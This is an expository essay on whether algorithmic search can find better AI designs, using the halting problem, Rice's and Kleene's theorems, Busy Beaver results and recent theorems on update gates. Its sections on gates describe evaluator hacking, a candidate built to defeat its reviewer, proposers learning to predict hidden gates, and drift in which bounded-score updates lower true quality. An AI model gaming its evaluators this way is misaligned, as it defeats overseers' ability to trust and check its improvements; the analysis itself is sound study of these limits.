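# Limits of algorithmic search for better AI designs, and what non-computable improvement would mean

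## Programs, search and what counts as a better design

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs a more capable AI system, which then designs an even more capable one. Many forecasts of superintelligence, meaning AI far above human ability in most fields, depend on this process. If the designing system is a computer program, its search for a successor is a computation, and mathematicians have known since the 1930s that there are questions no computation can answer. So there could be a better AI design that no program can find, recognise, or reach with a practical amount of computation.

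The classic argument for runaway improvement is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good concluded that the first such machine "is the last invention that man need ever make". He declined to guess what principles its successors would work on.

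Good's argument assumes, without saying so, that a better design exists at every step and that the machine at that step can find it. His definition compares machines with people, which supports at most one step of the argument. Suppose people build a machine M that can design better machines than people can. Because M is itself a human design, M can design something better than M, which we can call N. But the definition doesn't imply that N is a better designer than M. N might be better than M at chemistry and law but no better at building machines. Even the first step depends on what "surpass" means. If M surpasses human engineers only by building machines of the same quality in a thousandth of the time, M may be unable to build anything better than itself.

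The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out the argument in premises that can be challenged one at a time. The step from human-level AI to something more intelligent depends on what he calls an extendible method, "a method that can easily be improved, yielding more intelligent systems". Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but it is not extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation, a close simulation of a brain's internal processes, is not extendible either, because beyond a certain point a more faithful copy is no more intelligent. Chalmers expects direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution to be extendible, because people can usually improve a program or a learning algorithm. That is plausible for the next improvement but gives little reason to expect the hundredth,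 since a method may be extendible for a while and then stop.

For the later steps Chalmers relies on a "proportionality thesis", under which increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Let G(x) measure some capacity of a system x, and let G′(x) be the highest G among the systems x can create. Chalmers requires that G′(x) > G(x) for the starting system, and that whenever one system's G exceeds another's by some ratio, its G′ exceeds the other's by at least the same ratio. Let δ be the ratio of the first successor's G to the starting system's. If every system builds the best successor it can, each generation multiplies G by at least δ, so G grows at least δⁿ-fold in n generations. With δ = 1.1, G grows a hundredfold within 49 generations.

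Without the thesis, returns could diminish. Chalmers considers a case in which a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then to 2.5%, and so on. Those gains compound to a total improvement of less than 22%, however many generations there are.

G′(x) implicitly includes the search for a better design, because it counts only designs that x is able to create. A superb design that x could never find adds nothing. Chalmers wonders whether small uphill steps, and leaps to promising areas some distance away, might never reach certain regions of "intelligence space". He compares these regions to inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite numbers too large for the usual operations of set theory to build up from smaller ones. Even if so, he thinks steps and leaps would still carry the process far beyond ordinary human capacities.

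In *Self-improving AI*, John Storrs Hall (2007) distinguishes the ability to build an equal from the ability to improve without limit. If humans can, given enough time, build an AI equal to a human, that AI could build another equal. But Hall finds "no logical implication" that the human or the AI could go on to improve itself without bound, since each new AI could be no more capable than the last. He calls the level of capability at which a program can improve itself without limit "universality", and asks whether such a level exists and whether human intelligence has reached it.

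Hall's evidence against universality is mostly examples of systems that reached a limit. Chimpanzees learn, but they will never create even a chimp-level AI. AM and Eurisko, two discovery programs by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, appeared to work well and then stalled. Another argument against it is that a system learns quickly because it favours some kinds of pattern over others, and the stronger this bias, the less general the learning. Hall's evidence for universality is the scientific community, which has repeatedly replaced its own ways of thinking and shows no sign of an upper bound. He concludes that universality is possible and that science is an example of it.

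That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. A few centuries of progress without hitting a ceiling would be expected whether there is no ceiling or a distant one. Hall's case makes a ceiling just above the individual human mind look unlikely, but drawing a stronger conclusion requires more precise concepts than "level" and "improve".

### Designs as numbered programs

A design here means a finite description of an AI system, such as its code and its weights, the numbers that training sets in a neural network. A computer stores any such description as a string of 0s and 1s. We can list these strings by length, and in numerical order within each length: 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000 and so on. Each design's number is its position in the list, so the string 10 is number 5, and programs can be numbered the same way. A few lines of code can print this list, and any possible AI design, including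 the best ones, will appear if the code runs long enough.

An algorithmic search is a program that generates candidate designs and selects among them. Generating a better design is never the obstacle in principle, but selecting it and supplying the computation required are difficult. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) describes a brute-force version that considers every string up to some size and picks one that it can prove to be an improvement. Yampolskiy says this method is guaranteed to find a superior solution if one exists, but is infeasible in practice. However, the guarantee covers only improvements that have a proof. The alternative is a system with enough scientific competence to engineer and test its own replacement. Yampolskiy considers it the fundamental open problem of the field whether any system can deliberately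 invent a more capable one.

Selecting among designs means answering questions about programs, and computability theory is the study of which questions a program can answer. A function is computable if some program halts with the right answer on every input. For example, the factorial is computable because a program can multiply the whole numbers from 1 up to its input, as in 5! = 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5.

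Mundici and Sieg (1998), in *Computability theory*, point out that the definition of "computable" sets no limit on the time or memory a computation may use. For example, it is computable whether a logical formula is true under every assignment of "true" and "false" to its variables, because a truth table can check them all. But with 60 variables the table has 2⁶⁰ rows, and a machine that checked a billion rows a second would need more than 36 years.

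"Some program" here means any program that a Turing machine can run. A Turing machine is an abstract device that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a finite table of rules, and ordinary programming languages can express whatever it can do. According to the Church–Turing thesis, which Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proposed independently in the 1930s, a Turing machine can carry out every effective method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) defines an effective method as one that has finitely many exact instructions, produces its result in finitely many steps, requires no insight or ingenuity, and is simple enough that a person could carry it out with paper and pencil.

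"Effective" began as an informal notion, so much of the support for the thesis is accumulated evidence. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* lists the main points. Every effectively calculable function examined so far has turned out to be computable by a Turing machine. Every known way of building new calculable functions from old ones has a counterpart for Turing machines. Attempts at an exact definition have all picked out the same class of functions, despite very different starting points. That agreement would be hard to explain if the definitions had missed something. However, the thesis is only about calculation by rule. A separate claim, the physical Church–Turing thesis, concerns whether a physical device could compute what no rule-follower can.

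### The halting problem, lists and oracles

Some functions are not computable, because there are more functions than programs to compute them. Programs can be numbered with whole numbers, and Georg Cantor proved in 1874 that there are more real numbers than whole numbers. Each real number defines a function that takes n and returns the number's nth digit, so there are at least as many functions as real numbers.

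The halting problem is to decide whether a given program ever stops on a given input. It is a useful example of a problem no algorithm can solve, and a counting argument does not produce one. Enderton's *Computability Theory* lists its unsolvability among the basic results of the subject, and the proof is short.

Suppose a program H always halts and correctly reports whether any program p halts on any input x. We can then use H to write another program, D. D takes the text of a program p and runs H to check whether p halts when given its own text as input. If H reports "halts", D goes into an endless loop. If H reports "does not halt", D stops at once. Suppose D is run on its own text. If D stops, H must have reported that D does not halt. If D loops forever, H must have reported that D halts. H is wrong either way, so no such H exists.

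The proof shows that no single procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it halts. A program whose only instruction is "print 1 and stop" clearly halts, and people can still settle many harder cases by careful reasoning.

The halting problem is unsolvable even for programs that need no input, since a programmer can always write the input into the program. But a program can list all the input-free programs that halt. It numbers them, runs the first for one step, then the first two for two steps each, then the first three for three steps each, and so on, printing the number of each program when it stops. Every program that halts eventually appears on the list. A set is computably enumerable when a program can list its members in this way, even if no program can decide what is left out. The programs that never halt do not form such a set. If a program could list them too, one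 could solve the halting problem by running both lists and waiting to see on which one a given program appeared.

Mathematicians use oracles to study what lies past this limit. An oracle is an imagined device that answers every question of a given kind, even a kind that no program can answer. A program with a halting oracle could settle Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. It would write a second program that checks the even numbers in order and halts at the first exception, then ask the oracle whether that program halts. But programs that use the oracle also either halt or run forever, and repeating the construction of D for them shows that none of them can determine, for every such program, whether it halts.

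### Better at what?

A score is a function that gives each design a number for how well it does a task. Chalmers's G is one example. A simpler one is the number of additions, out of 100, that a design gets right in one minute, which a program can compute. Another score gives a design 1 if it eventually finishes its work and 0 if it runs forever. Every design has one of these two values, but a program that computed this score for all designs would solve the halting problem, so the score is non-computable. Adding a time limit makes it computable but changes what it measures. With a one-minute limit, a design that needs 61 seconds gets the same score as one that never finishes.

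"Better" means "higher on some score", and different tasks give different scores. If design A scores 90 out of 100 at arithmetic and 40 at translation, while design B scores 60 and 80, each is better at one task, and ranking them overall takes a further decision. An average would rank them, but the result depends on the weights. B wins by 70 to 65 if the tasks are weighted equally, but A wins by 77.5 to 65 if arithmetic gets three quarters of the weight. Yampolskiy sees the same difficulty in general-purpose software, where a gain in one area may go with a loss in another. He falls back on machine-friendly IQ tests as an approximation, which fixes a ranking by choosing the tasks.

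The choice of scale also affects whether progress counts as an "explosion". Chalmers admits that if his argument succeeds for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for a rescaled one, perhaps a logarithmic one. For example, if three generations of machines score 10, 100 and 1,000, their scores grow tenfold each time. On a base-10 logarithmic scale they score 1, 2 and 3, so the growth factor falls from 2 to 1.5. Rescaling keeps the machines in the same order, and whether a better design exists depends only on that order.

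Everyday talk of a better AI also mixes up speed, accuracy and range. Chalmers stipulates that a system that only becomes faster does not become more intelligent. But Hall imagines human-level software running a thousand times as fast as a person, reading a book in one second and finishing a college course in ten minutes, and he finds it hard not to consider such a mind strictly more powerful. Still, running faster does not imply that a machine can ultimately do more. A thousandfold speed-up would cut the 36-year truth table to about two weeks, but it would not make the halting problem solvable.

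A design's accuracy is how often its answers are right, or how close they come. Two sorting programs that always produce the same lists are equally accurate, even if one is much slower. A score is extensional if it depends only on what a program outputs for each input, not on how the program is written. Accuracy with no time limit is extensional, but speed is not. This difference affects whether any general test can recognise an improvement.

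Range, the ability to do more kinds of task, can be understood in two senses. Turing described a universal machine that imitates any other Turing machine once its tape holds a description of that machine, and almost every modern digital computer follows the same plan. In one sense, an ordinary computer with enough memory can therefore already do whatever any program can do, provided that someone supplies the program. In the narrower sense that is useful for self-improvement, a design gains range when it can do a new task as it stands, without anyone giving it the solution. A system that performs a task no program can perform, such as answering every halting question, would go beyond all such gains, and no new program for an ordinary computer would provide that ability.

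## Four ways a better design could be out of reach

If an AI design q is a program, some algorithm can print it, even if q is better than every design in use. The code that prints the list of all designs will print q after a finite number of steps, and a program whose only instruction is "print q" will print it immediately. The claim that no algorithm could ever find q is therefore false if finding q only means printing it, but the claim could mean four other things.

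A search might output a better design but have no way to recognise it. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) defines improvement by a score J, which may be non-computable. A design q is a strict improvement over p if J(q) > J(p). A gate is a program that decides whether to replace p with q, and it must always halt with a yes or a no. If no gate is right in every case, a search can find a better design and reject it.

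Even if every design has a better one, there might be no uniform method for finding it, meaning no single program that can take any design and produce a better one. People might still find improvements one at a time, with a new idea for each.

The better system might not be a program. For example, a device that answered every halting question would not be on the list of designs.

The search might also need too much computation. A thousand bits hold only 125 characters of code, but there are about 10³⁰¹ different strings of that length, far more than any computer could try. Even if one of them were a better design and a gate could detect it, a brute-force search might never reach it.

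### Separate answers and uniform methods

Even if for every p there is a better q, there may be no program that finds such a q when given p. That would take a stronger condition, that there is a computable f such that f(p) is better than p for every p.

The halting problem has the same structure. For any given program, one of two very short programs, "print 'it halts'" or "print 'it runs forever'", correctly reports whether the given program halts. But no single program does this correctly for all programs.

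Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, applies this distinction to an agent that learns a yes-or-no rule by asking a teacher. In one example, the rule concerns the last three binary digits of a number. The teacher has secretly chosen which of the three positions count, and the answer is "yes" if the digits in those positions add up to an odd number. There are eight possible rules, and a programmer could write a tiny program with any one of them built in. But a learner that doesn't know which rule the teacher chose has to ask, and choose its questions well. Asking about 1, 2 and 4 is enough to identify the rule, because each of those numbers has a single 1 among its digits. Asking about 3, 5 and 6 leaves two possible rules, because the answer for 6 follows from the other two.

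Lu also proves that sometimes no single method can find the right questions for every case. Suppose two programs always halt with a yes or a no, and a programmer wants a finite set of test inputs such that, if the programs agree on the tests, they agree everywhere. Such a set always exists and needs at most one member. If the programs agree everywhere, the empty set works, and if they differ, one input on which they differ is enough. But no program can produce a valid test set for every pair.

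The reason is that such a program would solve the halting problem. Given any program M that needs no input, let the first program of the pair always answer "no". On input x, let the second run M for x steps and answer "yes" if M has halted by then and "no" otherwise. If M halts at step t, the two programs disagree exactly when x is at least t, so a valid test set must contain such an input. We can therefore run the second program on each test input. If any answer is "yes", M halts; otherwise, M runs forever.

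### Kleene's recursion theorem and improvers

An improver turns any design into a better one. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows that, for a large class of scores, no improver is computable.

φₚ denotes the function that program p computes, which has no value on inputs where p runs forever. Moser and colleagues state Kleene's recursion theorem as follows: for any computable f that turns every program number into a program number, there is a program e with φₑ = φ_f(e). In other words, however f rewrites programs, at least one program behaves the same after the rewriting. For example, if f turns each program p into a program that prints the number p, then e behaves just like f(e), so e prints its own number.

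To prove this, let s be an operation that turns a program x into a new program s(x). On input y, s(x) first runs x on x's own number, then treats the result as the number of another program and runs that program on y. The operation s always halts because it only writes the new program and does not run it. Now let v be a program that computes f(s(x)) from x, and let e = s(v). On input y, program e runs v on v's own number and gets f(s(v)), which is f(e). It then runs program f(e) on y. So e and f(e) compute the same function.

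Moser and colleagues use this theorem against gates. The following argument, which is not from their paper, applies it to improvers. Suppose a score J is extensional, meaning that it depends only on what a program computes, and every program has a better one under J. Then the function that sends each program p to the first program q on the list with J(q) > J(p) is an improver. Suppose some computable function f were also an improver. By the recursion theorem, there is a program e that computes the same function as f(e). Because J is extensional, J(f(e)) = J(e), so f does not improve e, and therefore no computable improver exists.

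Every computable f fails on infinitely many programs, so patching the failures doesn't help. If f failed on only finitely many, a programmer could store a better program for each of them in a table and build the table into f. The patched f would be a computable improver, which is impossible. There is also no program that can recognise every improvement under such a score, which can be proved separately from Rice's theorem. If there were, it could be used to search the list of designs until it found a better one, and that search would be a computable improver.

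Both assumptions matter. If a score rewarded longer code, adding a comment would improve any program, but that score is not extensional. Scores that count speed or memory, which developers usually care about, are not extensional either. A score with a highest possible value, such as 100 out of 100, can have a best design, in which case no improver of any kind exists.

Even when the assumptions hold, the theorem may exclude very little. Consider programs that take a whole number n and return a whole number, and rank one program above another if its output is larger for every n beyond some point. A program for n² ranks above a program for 100n, because n² is larger whenever n is above 100. Programs that fail to halt on some input share the lowest rank. This ranking is extensional, and for every program there is one that ranks higher.

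Now let f modify each program to add one to its output. This improves every program that always halts. It fails only on programs that run forever on some input, since there is then no output to add one to. The program e given by the theorem is one of these. Any output it produced would have to equal itself plus one, so e never halts on any input. A stronger f might replace every faulty program with one that works, but it would first have to determine which programs are faulty.

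A developer who started with a program that always halts could apply "add one" forever and get a better program each time. The theorem therefore does not rule out mechanical improvement of well-behaved designs. But endless improvement may not lead far. Starting from a program that returns n, the improver produces programs that return n + 1, n + 2, n + 3, and so on, and a program that returns 2n beats each of them once n is large enough.

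### The Busy Beaver contest

In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó invented a game that works well as a toy version of AI design. The entrants are Turing machines with two symbols, 0 and 1, and n states, each of which is a row in the machine's table of rules. Each machine starts on a tape filled with 0s. Machines that never halt are disqualified. The winner, called the n-state Busy Beaver, is the machine that takes the most steps before halting, and BB(n) is the number of steps it takes.

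Aaronson's *The Busy Beaver Frontier* gives a winner of the two-state contest that is small enough to follow by hand. In state A, the machine writes a 1 and switches to state B, moving right if it read a 0 and left if it read a 1. In state B, it writes a 1, moves left and switches to A if it read a 0, and halts if it read a 1. Starting in state A, it writes four 1s and halts on its sixth step. No two-state machine that halts takes longer, so BB(2) = 6.

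The values for one to four states are 1, 6, 21 and 107. For five states, Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, prove that the value is 47,176,870. This is the complete design of the champion:

| State | If it reads 0 | If it reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, go to C |
| B | write 1, move right, go to C | write 1, move right, go to B |
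| C | write 1, move right, go to D | write 0, move left, go to E |
| D | write 1, move left, go to A | write 1, move left, go to D |
| E | halt | write 0, move left, go to A |

Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found this machine in 1989, but proving that it was the winner took another 35 years. An ordinary computer can easily run a machine for 47 million steps. The hard part was proving that every five-state machine still running after that would run forever.

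There are about 16.7 trillion possible five-state tables. Many differ only in the names of their states, or in instructions that the machine never reaches, and removing these duplicates leaves 181,385,789 machines. An online collaboration wrote programs called deciders, each of which determines whether certain kinds of machines halt. Most deciders look for a set of situations that includes the machine's starting point, includes no situation in which it halts, and has no step leading out of it. If such a set exists, the machine never halts. The deciders left 13 machines unsettled, and each needed its own proof. One runs for more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps before settling into an endless loop. In 2024 a contributor known as mxdys completed the proof in Coq, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument.

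Every champion is a finite table like this one, so for each n there is a program that prints the n-state champion. But no program prints the champion for every n. If one did, we could run each champion until it halted and count its steps to get BB(n). We could then solve the halting problem by running any n-state machine for BB(n) steps, because a machine that had not halted by then never would.

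Aaronson points out that any upper bound on BB(n) would also be enough to solve the halting problem, so no program can compute even a rough bound for every n. A player with a halting oracle could win every round by discarding the machines that never halt and running the rest until they stop. That player would be a non-computable successor to any program in the contest.

We can use this result to build a score under which mechanical improvement fails even for well-behaved designs. The score, which we call rank, applies to programs that need no input. If a program prints a whole number and then halts, its rank is the largest k for which that number is at least BB(k). For example, a program that prints 50 and halts has rank 3, because 50 lies between BB(3) = 21 and BB(4) = 107. All other programs have rank 0. For every program there is another with a higher rank, because for any k some program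 prints BB(k + 1) and halts.

Suppose an improver only had to turn each halting program into a halting program of higher rank. Starting with "print 1", which has rank 1, and applying the improver k − 1 times would give a program that prints a number at least as large as BB(k). Doing this for every k would give a computable upper bound on BB, which cannot exist, so no program can be such an improver. Whether a program can improve every halting design therefore depends on the score. Adding one to the output is enough under the ranking by eventual size, but repeated improvement under the ranking used here requires outputs that grow faster than any program can make them.

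### Six states

Nobody knows the value of BB(6). According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, where the contest's researchers record their results, mxdys found the current champion in June 2025. Blanchard and colleagues report that it runs for more than 2↑↑↑5 steps, in a notation for repeated exponentiation. A "tower" of four 2s is 2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, or 65,536. The number 2↑↑↑5 is a tower of 2s whose height is the value of a tower of 65,536 2s. Even the 2022 record was too large to write out in decimal with a digit on every atom in the universe, according to Quanta Magazine (2025). The current champion runs for too long to be verified by running it, so its discoverer had to prove that it halts.

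A longer-running machine may still be among the undecided cases. Blanchard and colleagues counted about 1,214 in 2025, and BusyBeaverWiki listed 608 on 30 October 2026. The count had fallen from 964 on 8 September to 797 on 30 September, and *TMBR* (2026), BusyBeaverWiki's monthly bulletin, attributes that month's rise in solved machines largely to AI solvers. This progress is compatible with the theorem, which rules out one program that settles every machine of every size but does not prevent programs from settling any particular machine, or all the machines with six states.

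Some of the remaining machines look much harder than the rest. One of them, Antihydra, in effect starts with the number 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 3/2, rounding down to a whole number, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60 and so on. It halts only if the sequence ever contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. If odd and even numbers turn up as if at random, the chance of this is about 1 in 10 to the power of 224 million. But that doesn't prove that Antihydra runs forever, and the question resembles the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about a similar rule. Researchers call machines like this Cryptids.

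The Russian-language news report *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин* (October 2026) describes a system that researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Cambridge built on the Gemini language model. The system found rules that describe the behaviour of 11 six-state machines many steps at a time, and proved the rules correct with the proof checker Lean. But nobody yet knows whether any of the 11 halts. Even an exact, compact description of what a program does may not be enough to predict whether it will ever finish.

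Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the value of BB(6), though they note that such predictions have a poor record. Radó wrote in 1963 that the four-state case seemed "entirely hopeless at present", and Allen Brady proved its value 20 years later. In 1990 Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove the five-state value.

### Machines that set theory cannot settle

Larger machines can encode famous open problems. For example, a 25-state machine can search for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture. Anyone who knew BB(25) could in principle settle the conjecture by running this machine for that many steps.

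Other machines run forever, but the standard axioms of mathematics cannot prove that they do. These axioms are Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), usually with the axiom of choice added. A machine can search through every possible proof in ZF and halt if it finds a contradiction, such as a proof that 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, the machine never halts. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent ZF cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that this machine runs forever.

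If the machine has N states, ZF cannot prove the value of BB(N) either. Given that value, one could run the machine for BB(N) steps, see that it had not halted, and conclude that it never would. This would prove that ZF is consistent. The same holds for any larger number of states.

Researchers have been trying to find the smallest such machine. Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson published the first explicit one in 2016. It has 7,910 states and relies on a related statement about set theory. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, the smallest known machine had 432 states from August 2025 until 11 October 2026, and then four new machines lowered the record to 215 in ten days. Two of the four discoverers worked with ChatGPT, and the 215-state machine has a proof in Rocq (formerly Coq). The smallest n for which ZF cannot prove the value of BB(n) is therefore between 6 and 215, and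 adding the axiom of choice makes no difference.

Aaronson conjectured in his survey that 20 states would be enough. After the 2025 record for six states, he wrote in the comments on his blog post *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* that he should lower his guess. Neither guess has been proved, but both reflect how complicated very small machines have turned out to be.

A stronger set of axioms can settle a machine that ZF cannot. For example, it can prove that ZF is consistent, and so prove that the 215-state machine never halts. But the stronger axioms also have a limit at some larger number of states, as does any other sound set of axioms that a program can list. Aaronson adds that no systematic method can find a stronger set each time. If a program could supply true axioms strong enough to settle BB(n) for every n, another program could search their consequences for the value, and BB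 would be computable.

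## Why no general test can recognise every improvement

If scores are extensional, no program can take any two designs and always report correctly whether the second is better. This follows from a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951.

Rice's theorem concerns properties that depend only on what a program computes, such as "returns the square of its input". A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. The theorem states that, for any non-trivial property of this kind, no program can correctly decide which programs have it. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as "has fewer than 100 lines", which are often easy to check.

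The proof turns a checker for such a property into a solution of the halting problem. Suppose a program C always halts and correctly reports whether any given program computes squares. To find out whether a program M halts, we write a program t that takes a number n, runs M, and then returns n². This program computes squares if M halts, and never returns anything if M runs forever. Running C on t would therefore show whether M halts. For another property, we replace the squaring step with any program that has the property. If programs that never return anything have it, we apply the argument to the opposite property instead.

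Let p be the design in use, and suppose the score is extensional. If at least one better design exists, the property "better than p" is non-trivial, because p itself lacks it. No program can then decide, for every design, whether it is better than p. This applies even to a checker built specially for p, because the argument keeps p fixed.

In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) use Rice's theorem to prove a similar result about programs whose expected performance reaches a set threshold. They also prove that a self-modifying program of a suitable form can turn itself into any other program in finitely many steps. It does this by working through an enumeration and accepting every change, much as the program that lists all designs eventually prints the best ones. Such a program can therefore reach an improvement without a general test for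 recognising improvements.

### A candidate that is good only if the gate rejects it

Moser and colleagues study gates that decide whether to replace the current design p with a candidate q. A gate is sound if it accepts only designs better than the current one, and complete if it accepts all such designs. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. They prove that no gate can be both sound and complete (Theorem 1).

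In the proof, a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 and halts when given the input 0, and it scores 0 otherwise. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so its score is 0. Given any gate V, we can build a candidate q that runs V on the pair (p, q), then outputs 0 if V accepts q and 1 if V rejects it. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own number in this way.

If V accepts q, then q scores 0 and is no better than p, so V is not sound. If V rejects q, then q scores 1, so V is not complete.

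Suppose V runs each candidate for up to a million steps and accepts it if it outputs 1 by then. The candidate q starts by running V on its own code, which means simulating a million steps of q. This takes at least a million steps, so q has produced no output by the deadline, and V rejects it. Then q outputs 1, so V has rejected a real improvement for being slow. If V instead accepts any program whose code contains the instruction "output 1", it wrongly accepts q, which then outputs 0.

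The same construction works for any extensional score under which one program is better than another. For translation, q behaves like a bad translator if V accepts it and like a good translator if V rejects it, instead of outputting 0 or 1. The score could also be an agent's expected reward in an uncertain environment. Different scores alone aren't enough, though, because a design that is better at arithmetic and one that is better at translation can't be ranked without agreed weights for the two skills.

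Moser and colleagues acknowledge that Theorem 1 is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. Their proof adds an explicit candidate, q, on which the gate fails. They describe it as a formal counterpart of evaluator hacking, in which a system learns what its reviewer accepts and produces that instead of good work. The two are only partly alike, because evaluator hacking usually exploits a gap between the test and the real goal, which a better test would narrow. q defeats even a gate designed to measure exactly the right score, but it has to run the whole gate inside itself to do so.

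### Searching instead of testing

A self-improving system might only need to find one improvement whenever the proposals include one, rather than judge every candidate correctly. Moser and colleagues model this with a searcher, a program that always halts. It receives p and the code of a generator that produces a numbered list of proposals, and it must either return one of the proposals or report that it found no improvement. The searcher is sound if it returns only improvements, and weakly complete if it returns a proposal whenever the list contains an improvement.

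By Theorem 2, no searcher is both sound and weakly complete for every generator. Rice's theorem does not settle this, because a searcher needs only one success and can analyse how the generator works. To prove Theorem 2, we take any searcher S and build a generator that proposes a new candidate q first and p every time after that. The candidate q runs S on this generator. If S returns q, q outputs 0. Otherwise, q outputs 1.

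If p scores 0 as before, S fails whatever it does. If it returns q, then q scores 0 and is no better than p. If it returns p, it has returned the design already in use. If it reports no improvement, then q scores 1 and S has missed it.

If S did not have to choose from the list, it could ignore the generator and return "print 1", which is better than p. Theorem 2 limits how well a program can select from proposals it has no reason to trust. It does not cover inventing an improvement from scratch, and it does not rule out a searcher that works perfectly with one well-understood generator.

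The proofs use methods that logicians had developed by the early 1950s, and Moser and colleagues claim no new techniques. They do claim a new exact model of a loop of proposed and tested updates, and new results about searchers, random gates and long chains of updates that Rice's theorem does not state. They have also written their three main theorems in a form that the proof checker Lean can verify.

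### Random, hidden and changing gates

Flipping coins can stop q from predicting a gate's decision, but it does not let a gate that always halts reliably recognise every improvement. Suppose a random gate accepts each real improvement with probability at least 2/3, and anything else with probability at most 1/3. If the gate always halts, whichever way the coins fall, it can use only finitely many sequences of flips on a given pair of designs. A second gate could try them all, work out the probability that the first gate accepts, and accept whenever that probability is at least 1/2. For example, if the first gate flips three coins and accepts on six of the eight possible sequences, its probability of accepting is 3/4, so the second gate accepts. The second gate would use no coins and would always be right, which is impossible by Theorem 1.

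Hiding the gate's code prevents some proposers from constructing q, but q still exists and the gate still classifies it incorrectly. Secrecy also becomes less effective as proposers learn to predict the gate. Moser and colleagues point out that they can do this by querying it, observing which proposals pass, or reading leaked review comments.

A gate could instead keep a memory and change its behaviour over time. But at any moment its memory is in a particular state, and a gate with a fixed state is an ordinary gate. Some candidate therefore defeats it in that state, though a different one may defeat it later. A panel of automated reviewers has the same limit, because several programs with a fixed rule for combining their verdicts are equivalent to one program.

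A gate that consults a person is not a program, so the theorems do not apply to it. Moser and colleagues take this as a reason to base some decisions on something outside the automated loop. But the lack of a theorem about people is not evidence that they can do what programs cannot. A reviewer who follows a fixed checklist carries out an effective method, and by the Church–Turing thesis a program could do the same. Reviewers who use their own judgement can also get stuck. Suppose p runs the six-state machine Antihydra and outputs 1 if it ever halts, while q outputs 1 immediately. Then q is better than p exactly when Antihydra runs forever, and nobody has been able to determine whether it does.

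### Gates with a time limit

The theorems depend on a score that counts what a program does however long it runs. Moser and colleagues show that a time limit removes the difficulty. Their bounded score gives a program 1 if it outputs 1 and halts within T steps, and 0 otherwise. The searcher considers at most B proposals and allows the generator a fixed number of steps to produce each one. It runs p and each proposal for up to T steps, and returns the first proposal that scores higher than p. By Theorem 3, this searcher always halts and is sound and weakly complete for the bounded score, if the generator produces its proposals within the steps allowed.

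For example, with 100 proposals and a limit of a million steps for every run, the searcher simulates at most 201 million steps: 100 million to generate the proposals, 100 million to test them and a million to test p. The limits can vary from case to case, as long as a program can calculate them in advance.

The self-referential candidate, q, now fails because it runs out of time. It has to run the searcher to find out what the searcher will do, and the searcher spends up to T steps on q alone. So q cannot finish within T steps, its bounded score is 0, and the searcher correctly rejects it as an improvement. By the original score, however, q is still an improvement, because it eventually outputs 1.

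When an agent interacts with an environment over many steps, a time limit is not always enough to make improvement testable. Moser and colleagues prove that a program can calculate the agent's expected reward exactly if there are finitely many steps, actions and observations, a limit on the computation at each step, and rewards and probabilities that are computable fractions. With 10 possible observations at each of six steps, there are at most a million sequences of observations to check. If the rewards can be arbitrary computable real numbers, a program can approximate two expected rewards as closely as it likes but may never determine whether they are equal. A cautious gate can therefore require the approximations to show that q is better by some minimum margin before accepting it.

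### Errors over many updates

A perfect gate for the bounded score can still make a design worse. Suppose there are six tasks and a limit of one minute for each. The true score counts the tasks a design eventually gets right, while the bounded score counts those it gets right within the minute. The original design, p₀, gets all six right but takes 61 seconds over each. Every update makes the design fast at one more task and causes it to fail another:

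| Design | Right within a minute | Right after 61 seconds | Wrong | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| p₁ | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| p₂ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| p₃ | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The gate accepts all three updates, and each acceptance is correct by the bounded score. That score rises from 0 to 3, while the true score falls from 6 to 3. Comparing p₃ with p₀ instead of p₂ wouldn't help, because p₃ also has a higher bounded score than p₀. Moser and colleagues prove in Proposition 2 that such chains exist for any even number of tasks, even if no program cheats or refers to itself.

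They call this effect drift and suggest occasional tests with a longer time limit. A two-minute limit would give p₀ a score of 6 and p₃ a score of 3, exposing the loss. But for any fixed limit, someone could write a similar chain with longer delays. It is an open question how fast drift can grow if the proposer adapts to the schedule of longer tests.

Proposition 2 proves that drift is possible but doesn't show that it is common. The designs in the proof were deliberately built to waste time. Also, whether p₃ is worse depends on what people want. If an answer after 61 seconds is useless, as it might be in controlling a vehicle, the bounded score is the right one and p₃ is not worse.

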